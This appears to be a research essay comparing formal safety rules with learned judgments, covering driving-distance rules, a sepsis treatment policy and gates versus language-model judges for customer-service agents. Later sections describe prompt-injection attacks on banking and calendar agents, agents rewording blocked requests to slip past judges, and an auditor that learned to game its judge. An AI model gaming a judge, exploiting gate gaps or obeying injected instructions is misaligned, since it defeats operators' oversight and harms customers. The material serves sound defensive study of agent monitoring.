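In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) measured how much of the time drivers broke a related safe-distance rule, rather than how many pairs of vehicles broke it. They assumed a one-second reaction time and used recordings of two places where traffic merges. Drivers broke the rule about 8% of the time at the German site and 4% at the Chinese one. About one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. An earlier evaluation found far fewer violations, which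 Esterle and colleagues attribute to its leaving out reaction time.

Similarly, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked 14.3 million recorded data points against a safe-distance rule and found that only a little over half of drivers obeyed it strictly.

### Fitting the rule to the drivers

If so many drivers break the rule safely, engineers might adjust its parameters until it fits them. Singh and colleagues tried three sets of parameters on highD. They took the first two from a calibration by Huang and colleagues, probably the one in Huang, Elli and colleagues' *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021), which used recorded driving in Los Angeles. Here is the distance each set requires when both cars travel at 30 m/s:

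| Parameters | Response time | Braking, rear / front car | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calibration | 1.92 s | 4.6 / 4.6 m/s² | 119 m |
| Second calibration | 0.12 s | 8.0 / 8.1 m/s² | 6 m |
| Third set | 0.75 s | 6 / 7 m/s² | 49 m |
| Matched to the German rule of thumb | 0.6 s | 6 / 8 m/s² | 53 m |

Two methods of fitting the same formula to human driving gave distances that differ by a factor of almost 20. Singh and colleagues found that the first set of parameters greatly overestimated the number of unsafe states, mainly because of its long response time. But the second set assumes a response in about an eighth of a second, which no human driver could manage. Drivers may manage with short gaps because they anticipate braking, which the calibration can represent only as a faster response. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests a response time of about two seconds for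 human drivers, which would give a required distance of 147 metres with the other parameters from the worked example.

The paper also compared RSS with many other measures for rating traffic situations. On highD, the measures agreed on whether a situation was safe 73% of the time on average. On a set of closed-course tests with 117 collisions in 1,366 incidents, they agreed 92% of the time. The measures therefore disagreed more in ordinary driving, where there are hardly any crashes to show which is right.

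A rule can also be loosened by changing a single assumption. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, replaced the rear car's maximum acceleration with its current acceleration and added a small gap for when the cars stand still. In the worked example, this would reduce the required distance from 53 metres to 37 plus the small gap if the rear car isn't accelerating. They tested both versions of the rule in automatic speed controllers on 6,146 car-following scenarios from Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. The looser rule allowed higher speeds and smaller gaps. In most of the near-crashes, one controller with the looser rule raised the average minimum time to collision from the human drivers' 1.65 seconds to 4.08. These tests are better evidence than a count of uneventful violations because they include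 situations that nearly went wrong.

Fitting parameters to uneventful driving can also make the rule unsafe. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting the movements of other vehicles, estimates braking limits from those vehicles' past movements to make RSS less conservative. But these movements show how hard drivers chose to brake, and they may have been able to brake much harder. Singh and colleagues derived a maximum deceleration of 4.4 m/s² for cars from highD. Using this figure for both cars in the worked example would reduce the distance to 40 metres. If the front driver braked at 8 m/s² in an emergency and the rear car managed only 4.4 m/s², the rear car would need 86 metres.

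The formula can also fail if the rear car brakes harder than the front one. Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* that RSS doesn't cover this case. The formula compares only where the cars stop, but they may collide before then. Suppose both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the rear car responds after one second without accelerating. If the front car brakes at 5 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, but the gap shrinks by 6.7 metres before the rear car slows to the front car's speed.

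### How much uneventful driving would be enough?

If none of the 99,656 violations in highD led to a crash, the 3/n rule puts the risk below about one crash per 33,000 violations, assuming the violations are independent and typical. This bound isn't very reassuring, because drivers commit these violations so often.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human fatality rate at about one per million hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driving too close is no deadlier than this, researchers would need about 3 million hours of it without a death. If each violation lasts ten seconds, highD contains only 277 hours of driving too close, and 3 million hours would take about 1.1 billion violations, almost 11,000 times as many as highD has. If drivers spend 8% of their time too close, as at the German merging site, they would have to drive 37.5 million hours in total. Shalev-Shwartz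 and colleagues want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, and showing that would require a thousand times as much evidence.

Comparing crash rates would take less data. Suppose drivers spend 8% of their time following too closely, but 30% of crashes start during that time. The crash rate when following too closely is then (0.30/0.08)/(0.70/0.92), or about 4.9 times the rate at a safe distance, even though nearly every violation ends without a crash. Crash records give some reason for concern. UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, a study by German insurers' accident researchers, began partly because accidents from insufficient following distance were increasing.

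Even a large amount of human data might not apply to a machine, because people may be able to recover from states that the machine can't. A driver 20 metres behind a van may be watching brake lights three cars ahead, or be ready to steer onto the hard shoulder. A machine that tracks only the van and can only brake needs a larger gap. A machine may also be able to recover from states that a person can't, since it usually responds faster.

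Other drivers may also behave differently around a machine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a simulator that correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving policy may be wrong about another policy that confuses the people nearby.

### Hazard rules for treating sepsis

In intensive care, bad outcomes are common enough to count, but their causes are harder to work out. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat low blood pressure in patients with sepsis with fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the right doses.

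Researchers at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician, a learned policy that recommends doses of both. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that they trained it on the records of 17,083 patients. The policy divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment. The training reward depended on whether the patient survived for 90 days.

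Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked this policy against four hazards they defined with expert clinicians. Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in mm Hg. Venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has.

| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | How often clinicians did it |
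|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressors and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B: maximum dose of vasopressors | Blood pressure above 95 | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid | Blood pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | 356 of 661 (53.9%) |
| D: maximum dose of fluid | Blood pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

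Across all 984,269 data points, clinicians made one of these decisions 21,489 times (2.18%) and the AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times (2.04%). The AI Clinician did significantly better on A, B and D, but the difference on C was not significant.

The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, an amount they found by trial and error. Hazardous decisions fell to 18,929 (1.92%), 12% below the clinicians' figure. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, probably to correct untreated low blood pressure. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Some of that drop was inevitable because the new reward included the penalties, so the drop doesn't show that more patients would die.

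The retrained policy still recommended most of the decisions classified as hazardous under the rules. A penalty only discourages a decision, whereas a shield would block it. If the retrained version kept the 750 states, they may also be too coarse. A policy that recommends one dose per state can't treat a blood pressure of 54 differently from one of 56 if both fall in the same state.

These figures show how often each policy broke the rules, but Festor and colleagues didn't measure what happened to patients after each kind of decision. Clinicians broke rule A in more than half of the cases where it applied, which could mean that they often neglect low blood pressure or that the rule is too strict. The patients they left untreated tended to be less ill, so some clinicians may have decided that the low blood pressure was tolerable. The data probably also included some dying patients whose doctors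 had stopped active treatment. Some violations of rule B may have been deliberate too, since doctors sometimes raise blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. Others may have been mistakes, such as leaving a patient on a high dose for too long.

Comparing death rates wouldn't settle the matter, because doctors may mainly treat the sicker patients. In that case, treatment could have saved lives even if 30% of treated patients died and only 10% of untreated ones did. The records also leave out things that doctors can see. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of unrecorded fluid loss. An AI system may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

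Later work hasn't resolved these questions. *Quantifying the impact* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's advice affects what doctors prescribe, not whether it helps patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a more recent review, concludes that most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective. It also reports that trials have not settled whether patients do better with more or less fluid early on.

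### Inferring rules from what experts do

In *constraint inference*, researchers try to infer rules from experts' behaviour instead of checking a rule that someone has already written. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with a description of the task and works out how often experts would take each route if nothing were forbidden, assuming they take better routes more often. It then looks for the constraint that makes the experts' recorded behaviour most probable.

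Suppose that, from the task alone, we would expect 30% of delivery drivers to take a certain shortcut, but none of 20 recorded drivers did. If the shortcut is allowed, the probability of this is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. If it is forbidden, the other routes share its 30%, and the recorded behaviour becomes about 1,250 times as likely. For a shortcut that we would expect only 1% of drivers to take, the same 20 recordings would become only 1.2 times as likely, so they would provide almost no evidence about whether it was forbidden.

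In its strict form, the method gives a constraint zero probability if even one expert breaks it. It would therefore reject the RSS distance and all four sepsis rules, since clinicians broke each sepsis rule at least 356 times. Such violations would be a poor reason to drop the rules, because experts make mistakes and take risks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Bayesian alternatives, which can give each possible constraint a probability and allow for some expert errors.

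States that experts visit freely are probably permitted, at least for people with their skills, but the states they avoid are harder to interpret. The delivery drivers may avoid the shortcut because it floods, has a toll, or isn't on their maps. If the task description leaves out the toll, the method will wrongly infer that the road is forbidden. Rule B has the same problem. Clinicians rarely give the maximum dose of vasopressors to patients with high blood pressure, but this may be because most of these patients don't need the drug, so the rarity of that dose is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Some newer methods use *positive-unlabelled learning*, which treats the states that experts visit as permitted and leaves the rest undecided.

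We can distinguish these explanations by finding cases where avoiding the state has serious drawbacks. If the main road closes and drivers accept an hour's detour instead of paying a small toll, the toll probably isn't what keeps them off the shortcut. They may know that the shortcut floods, or not know that it exists, so someone should ask them. If they take the shortcut as soon as the main road closes, they probably had no strong safety objection to it.

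Human practice includes few examples of some disputed states. Careful drivers are rarely 35 metres from a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, because they have usually started braking by then. The absence of such states from the recordings is consistent with both the formal model's prohibition and a preference for gentle braking.

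## What happens when the disputed step is taken by a language-model agent?

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, structured requests that make other software do something, such as cancel a booking. A company that uses an agent for customer service usually gives it a written policy and relies on the agent to follow it, but agents often don't. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent running on a small open model in τ²-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of the calls meant to change something broke the policy.

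A company can supervise such an agent in two ways. A *judge* is a second language model that reads the company's policy and the transcript and decides whether a tool call complies. It serves as the critic, but it assesses a step instead of predicting what will follow. A *gate* is a shield for tool calls, a program that blocks any call that breaks a rule derived from the policy. A disputed step is then a call that the judge approves and the gate blocks.

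In the car example, the dispute was about the grip of the road. With a language-model agent, the transcript usually shows what happened, and the dispute is often about what the policy means. The formal model can also fail here because someone has to translate the policy into rules and may do so incorrectly.

### One rule in two forms

The airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The judge reads this sentence along with the rest of the policy and the conversation. The gate uses a rule with three parts:

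- **Type:** forbidden
- **Tool:** `update_reservation_flights`
- **Condition:** `cabin_is_basic_economy`

When the agent calls this tool, the gate checks the reservation's cabin class in the results of earlier tool calls. If the class is basic economy, the gate blocks the call.

The gate blocks a permitted cabin upgrade, although its rule looks like a faithful translation. The agent uses the same tool to change a passenger's cabin class, which another clause allows if the passenger keeps their flights, even in basic economy. In all 15 refusals that Yu and colleagues examined under this rule, the agent was trying to change only the cabin. They classed four as wrongful. In the other 11, the judge objected for reasons the gate doesn't check, such as how the agent had presented the price.

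The researchers had also written a separate set of rules by hand to measure violations independently, but it contained the same mistake. All 228 of the gate's refusals in the airline tasks were correct under the handwritten rules, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed the mistake.

A correct translation can still rest on a wrong assumption about the world. In a banking test, the policy allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker who sent the account an unsolicited payment might appear in that history and become an approved recipient.

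### How translations fail

The *NOMOS* compiler prompts a language model five times to propose rules for each part of the policy, keeps the proposals that win a majority vote, and checks every rule against the list of available tools. This reduced 79 proposals to 10 rules for the airline, and 53 to 5 for a retail company. Most of the rest were duplicates, but 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones had structural defects.

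For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have done anything. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

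These checks find rules that can't function, but they miss working rules that mean the wrong thing. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. But the replay flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of such calls, and the basic-economy rule fell below that threshold.

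Mistranslation can also make a gate too permissive. One rule was meant to block messages to unknown recipients by checking a field called `recipient`, but the email tool's field was called `recipients`, so the rule never blocked an email. In another case, the policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for that event, but the rule checked only whether the user had asked for any change. The user had asked for an email, so the gate let the agent create a calendar event that an attacker had requested in text the agent read.

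Some clauses never become rules. The compiler extracted proposals from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. A gate permits whatever its rules don't mention, and readers of its log can't tell that a clause is missing.

### What disagreements revealed

Yu and colleagues used a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to audit their handwritten rules. They chose 160 calls, 60 of which the rules had marked as violations. The judge saw the conversation up to each call and only the clauses that the rules covered. It gave a verdict on 159 calls and disagreed with the rules on 77, so the two agreed about as often as chance would predict. The researchers then traced each disagreement to its cause:

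| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The judge got a fact wrong that the transcript settles | 30 |
| The two interpreted the policy differently | 43 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The judge made factual errors both when it objected to calls and when it passed them. Four times it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. Seven times it objected to a cabin change because a flight might already have departed, although every flight was in the future. It also passed six calls with miscalculated baggage charges.

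All 43 differences of interpretation involved the customer's confirmation. In 24 of them, the rules required a new confirmation for each change, while the judge accepted one "yes" for several changes that the agent had announced together. In the other 19, the rules didn't check the requirement that the agent list the details before asking for confirmation.

When the judge saw the full policy, it flagged 14 more calls under clauses that the rules left out, such as a change of destination. It covered more of the policy than the rules did but was less reliable on facts. The audit deliberately included many suspected violations, so it doesn't show how often the judge and the rules would disagree in ordinary use. Newer judges may make fewer factual errors.

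A second audit dealt directly with disputed steps. The researchers took conversations in which the agent had completed its task without a gate, and found 109 calls that the gate would have refused. The judge passed 57 of them:

- In 48, the customer had confirmed once and the agent had made more than one change. Who was right depends on how one reads the policy.
- In 6, the agent had not authenticated the customer, so the gate was right.
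- In 3, the basic-economy rule had blocked a permitted cabin change, so the judge was right.

The gate was right in six of the nine cases that had a clear answer. Nine cases are too few to estimate a general rate, especially since all three mistakes came from the same task. The more useful result is that 84% of the disputed steps came from a single ambiguity, which a clearer sentence in the policy could remove.

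### A judge that was too strict

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as an *auditor*. It plays a customer and tries to get a flight-booking agent to break one of 20 rules. During training, programs checked 16 of the rules, and a language-model judge helped check the other four. The auditor earned a reward for each violation these checks reported.

Two of the researchers later labelled 208 of the judge's cases by hand and agreed on 207:

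| | Humans found a violation | Humans found none |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge found a violation** | 38 | 121 |
| **Judge found none** | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 77% of the cases and the humans only 20%, so about three-quarters of its flags were wrong. This judge was too strict, which is the reverse of the usual dispute. Its repeated runs still agreed on more than 90% of labels, so consistency is poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

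A strict judge's approval is some evidence of compliance. Of the 48 cases this judge passed, 4 (8%) were violations, compared with 20% of all cases. But it passed so few compliant cases that using it to overrule a gate would rarely help.

Training one version of the auditor with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts and reinforces the better ones, made the problem worse. During training, the judge's reports of booking changes made without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A program that checked the actual tool calls confirmed none of these violations. The auditor had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge misread, much as the policies described earlier learned to exploit a faulty verifier. Another version, trained with DPO, which uses only the best and worst attempts, showed no such rise.

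The auditor could exploit the judge's strictness because it was rewarded for finding violations. If the same judge had rewarded the booking agent for complying, training would probably have favoured an agent that committed violations the judge missed, or one that avoided anything the judge might flag.

The absence of confirmed violations is good evidence that the judge's flags were false, but it barely tests whether the program would catch a real violation. The program can report an unconfirmed change only if the agent changes something, and the agent rarely did. In the final evaluation of the GRPO auditor, the agent made 461 searches but only 6 holds and 3 bookings.

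### Why rules block permitted calls

One cause of wrongful blocking is that people give permission in ordinary language. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements. By the paper's labels, a program could check 14 from the tool call alone. Another 10 also need the result of an earlier lookup, which a gate like the one in *NOMOS* can use. The remaining 19 depend on the conversation, for example on whether the customer declined insurance.

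They compared two ways to enforce this policy. ToolGuard is an existing system of programs that can look up records but can't read the conversation. The researchers' own verifier is a language model that reads the conversation, the policy and a generated checklist. These are the results for agents that had to succeed at a task four times out of four:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | Language-model verifier |
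|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard blocked 71–79% of attempted changes, and the verifier blocked 37–58%. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from a version of the verifier that had no checklist, the success rate on individual attempts at tasks that required a change fell from 26% to zero.

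In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a system that pays users when an agent breaks a promise. The agent's provider deposits money in advance, and a program checks the agent's recorded tool calls when a user makes a claim. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her email address. The program reported a violation because the address appeared only in his message, not in the structured list of permitted recipients. Unstructured information of this kind caused 15 of the system's 22 false alarms.

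The researchers' remedy is to record permissions as structured data. For example, they gave the customer-service agent a tool for requesting and recording the user's approval. Across three benchmarks, this kind of change raised the system's detection rate for runs with violations from 63.6% to 79.8%. False alarms rose from 20 to 22 among the 298 runs without violations. Most of those alarms came from a benchmark where the researchers had not changed the records, so the total is weak evidence about whether better records prevent false alarms. On the other two benchmarks, the reference labels came from a majority vote of three language models, which matched human labels in 51 of 60 sampled runs.

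Sometimes a user only implies permission. In a Slack test, Yu and colleagues used rules that let the agent write only to people, channels and links that the user had named. This stopped attackers from redirecting messages, but it also stopped the agent from opening a link that a colleague had posted, even when the user had asked for a summary of the article. The rules could not distinguish a harmless link that the agent found by reading from an attacker's link. The agent's success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.

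Rules can also be too literal, and so can a language model that applies a checklist. Kang and colleagues describe a verifier that blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of the single word "yes". In another task, it required a formal offer of insurance after the customer had already declined it. The agent had completed each task four times out of four without the verifier, but with it completed the first once and the second twice.

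The insurance error probably began in the checklist, which a language model had generated. The researchers found that 5 of its 48 items were stricter than the policy, for example by requiring the agent to tell the customer the price of insurance, which the policy only states. The checklist also gave some passengers three free bags instead of four and left out the ban on changing cabin after a flight has departed.

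Ambiguous clauses caused the other seven false alarms in the insurance study. One rule required the agent to read a document before sharing it. The system reported a violation when the agent shared a document without reading it, although the user had explicitly asked it to share that document. Yu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a customer confirmed a booking and the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. They defend this because a retry can differ from what the customer approved. That is a reasonable concern, but a gate could address it by accepting only retries with the same flights, passengers and price.

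### What formal checking adds

Formal checks are most useful for facts that a program can look up. Kang and colleagues found that their verifier twice passed a call because it relied on the agent's account of the facts. In one case, the agent said a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the balance was too low and the booking system rejected the payment. A gate that read the balance would have caught the error.

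In τ²-bench, the *NOMOS* gate cut the share of changes that broke a covered clause from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate, 116 instead of 353, but completed at least as many tasks. Its estimated chance of succeeding in three out of three attempts rose from 23% to 37%. The retail agent made almost as many changes as without the gate, so inactivity can't explain its improvement. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. Employees of the company that built the gate wrote the paper, and they have not released the gate's code.

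In the banking test, instructions hidden in the material the agent read achieved the attacker's goal in 46.5% of runs without the gate and in none of the 288 runs with it. In 8 of those 288 runs, the agent still sent an unrequested payment to someone in the transaction history, which the rules permitted.

Yu and colleagues also compared their gate with a language-model verifier based on the one in *POLICYGUARD*. Task success did not differ significantly, but the verifier made each conversation take 74% longer on average. Yu and colleagues also cite an earlier system in which four simple handwritten gates raised an airline agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%.

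The two approaches can work together. In the system that Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, propose, a language model extracts simple facts from the transcript and writes the rule in a formal language. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether the facts satisfy the rule. In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel room from 15 March. The solver checks two conditions:

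- total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true
- if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false

The system correctly rejects the trip, but the second condition mistranslates the user's request for the hotel to start *on* the day of arrival. The formula would also accept a room from 18 March, so the solver could give a logically correct answer that leaves the traveller without a bed for two nights.

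Across three benchmarks and seven agents, the method was 16.6% more accurate on average than language-model judges. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model also detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter model more than 90% of the time. Accuracy here means agreement with a majority vote of three leading language models, not with human reviewers. If those models misread a clause in the same way, a correct verdict would count as an error. Zhou and colleagues argue that a deceptive agent can't sway the solver, since the solver doesn't use the agent's explanations. That is true, but a language model still extracts some of the facts and could be misled.

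### Telling a translation error from a violation

The evidence suggests this division of labour:

| Type of clause | Better judged by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, amounts and other recorded facts | Formal rules | Was the booking made within 24 hours? |
| Whether and in what order calls occurred | Formal rules | Did the agent authenticate the customer first? |
| What a person meant or agreed to | Language-model judge | Does "please go ahead" count as confirmation? |
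| Clauses that no rule covers | Language-model judge | Did the agent recalculate the price? |
| Clauses with two reasonable readings | Neither | Does one "yes" cover several changes? |

When a judge passes a call that a gate has blocked, a reviewer can look for a translation error as follows:

1. Find the sentence in the policy that the rule came from. The *NOMOS* rules store this sentence for that purpose. If no sentence supports the rule, the translation has added a requirement.
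2. Check the facts in the tool results, without relying on the agent's or the judge's account. If the booking is 23 hours old, a judge that calls it too old is wrong.
3. Look for a case that the rule forbids and the policy permits. This means reading the nearby clauses as well, because the exception for cabin changes is not in the sentence about basic economy.
4. Look for a case that the rule permits and the policy forbids, such as the hotel room from 18 March. This won't settle the current dispute, but it may reveal a gap that an agent could later exploit.

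If the facts are right and the policy has no exception for the call, the violation is real. If the policy reasonably supports both verdicts, someone with authority over the policy has to choose a reading, because more evidence about the call won't help.

A reviewer who finds a translation error should also check the rule's other refusals, since the mistake will recur whenever the same situation does. The repair should be as narrow as possible. The telecoms rule that wrongly banned payment requests also stopped the agent from reactivating a phone line while a bill was overdue. In the recorded conversations, this second restriction blocked none of 44 legitimate calls, so Yu and colleagues kept it and treated only the ban on payment requests as faulty.

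## Who should prevail while the dispute is open, and who may change the rule?

Testing a disputed state can take months, so the system's operators must decide how it should act in the meantime. They can give the formal model a veto, weigh the model and the learned estimate by how reliable each has been, or ask a person to decide each case. They must also decide separately who may change the rule afterwards. For example, a bank can let its gate block a payment without letting the gate's programmers or the agent rewrite the payment policy.

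### A veto for the formal model

The argument for giving the formal model a veto comes from work such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which calls for guarantees that people can check before a system acts. Outsiders can read a specification and verify a proof, but they can't read a critic's weights in the same way. A policy trained to seek high value estimates also tends to end up where the critic is wrong, but training can't make a forbidden action permitted. The policy may find gaps in the formal model, but the model permits the action in those gaps, so there is no dispute to settle.

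The main objection to the veto is that the specification may be wrong, like the rule that blocked permitted cabin upgrades. Defenders can reply that the log records every wrong refusal, while a wrong permission may leave no trace until an accident. This is a good reply when a customer can wait an hour for a member of staff, but not in a case like Flight 903, where the pilots' displays went blank because a monitor applied a mistaken rule during a stall.

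A veto also can't enforce every rule. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate can fully enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step. "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" isn't such a rule, because the confirmation could always come later. The gate can't take back a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that would have confirmed it. A company could instead require the agent to confirm the first payment before making a second. A gate can enforce that rule, but the rule forbids some harmless sequences and doesn't guarantee a confirmation for the last payment.

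### Weighing both sides by their record

Under a veto, the safety model overrides the critic even when the critic is nearly always right. In the earlier example of routine operation, 96% of disputes were false alarms. An operator who has measured both sides' error rates could instead estimate the chance of harm in each dispute and allow the action when that chance is below the decision threshold.

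Ray describes the best that such weighing can achieve. Suppose a judge gives every proposed tool call a low, medium or high risk score:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of permitted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 70% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 10% |

Blocking only the high scores misses 20% of violations and blocks 10% of permitted calls. Blocking the medium scores as well cuts misses to 5% but raises wrongful blocks to 30%. Blocking half of the medium scores at random puts both rates halfway between. For each miss rate, there is a minimum rate of wrongful blocks that no combination of judges can go below using the same information. To do better on both counts, the operator needs new information, such as a grip reading or the balance on a gift card.

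Reliability estimates can fail when conditions change, though. Suppose the drawbacks of refusing justify a threshold of 5%. In routine operation, 3.6% of disputed states are unsafe, so the operator lets the system go ahead. If further training then produces the optimised policy from the same example, an operator still using the old estimate would let through all 2,798 disputed states, of which 1,800 are unsafe.

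Blocking a request can change what the agent does next. Suppose a judge misses 5% of forbidden payments, and an agent rewords a blocked request and tries again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Ray proves that neither a judge's scores on a fixed set of examples nor recordings of an agent running without a gate necessarily show how well a gate will work once its refusals affect the agent's behavior. Calibration on ordinary inputs also doesn't carry over to inputs that an attacker has reworded.

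Operators can keep auditing random cases and go back to refusing when the system enters unfamiliar conditions. But an audit detects a change only after some mistakes have happened.

### Asking a person each time

A person can notice things that neither side has in its data, such as a patient's unrecorded fluid loss or permission that a customer only implied. A person can also take responsibility for the decision. But most disputes may be false alarms, and people who see many false alarms stop paying attention.

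Hospitals have long experience of disagreements between doctors and safety software. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against rules about allergies, interactions and doses, and the doctor can override any alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found override rates between 49% and 96%.

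Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) checked whether the overrides were justified, in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The average hides a large difference between types of alert:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
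|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors dismissed allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. The override rate alone is therefore almost useless for judging whether a rule is too strict. Relaxing every rule that people override three-quarters of the time would improve the allergy alerts but make the kidney alerts dangerous.

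In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) judged that doctors were right to override medication alerts in 82% of 2,448 cases. Inappropriate overrides were followed by 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100, compared with 2.7 per 100 for appropriate ones.

These studies don't show that tiredness caused the bad overrides, since a doctor may have misjudged the patient. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence. The chance that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

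Reviewers of AI agents face a similar problem. The 1,404 disputes in the routine example would take 117 hours to review at five minutes each, and only one in 28 would involve an unsafe state. A reviewer who approved all of them without reading would be right 96% of the time, so accuracy can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. Planting a few known violations among the cases would expose careless reviewers.

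Even attentive reviewers may disagree. Ray mentions a 2026 analysis of agent guards that found only moderate agreement between risk annotations. Ray's own theory treats a human reviewer like a gate only if the reviewer never approves a violation. It gives no guarantee for a reviewer who sometimes approves one.

If reviewers have time for only 100 of the 1,404 disputes, they would do better to rank cases by how severe the harm in the witness is and how unfamiliar the state is, and to add some at random. Ranking cases by how worrying the critic scores them would put the critic's worst mistakes last.

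People can also save time by settling rules instead of individual cases. Someone with authority over the airline's policy could decide once whether a single "yes" covers several changes. A reviewer working case by case would have had to answer that question 48 times in Yu and colleagues' audit, perhaps inconsistently.

### When refusing is dangerous too

All this assumes the system can wait. An agent can hold an email until Monday, but the car at 35 metres reaches the obstacle in under two seconds. Ray's theory treats blocking as a safe default because it counts only the external effects of an agent's actions, and blocking has none. Ray notes that this leaves out delays and retries. The theory also wouldn't cover an agent that stops halfway through moving a database and leaves customers' records split between two systems.

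In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) classify states by whether a shield's veto works in them. They define the risk of an action as the probability of breaking the safety rule within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The agent's designers set a limit on this risk. In a *safe* state, every action is within the limit. In a *critical* state, only some actions are, so the shield can block the rest. In a *dangerous* state, every action exceeds the limit, although the rule hasn't been broken yet. In an *unsafe* state, the rule has already been broken.

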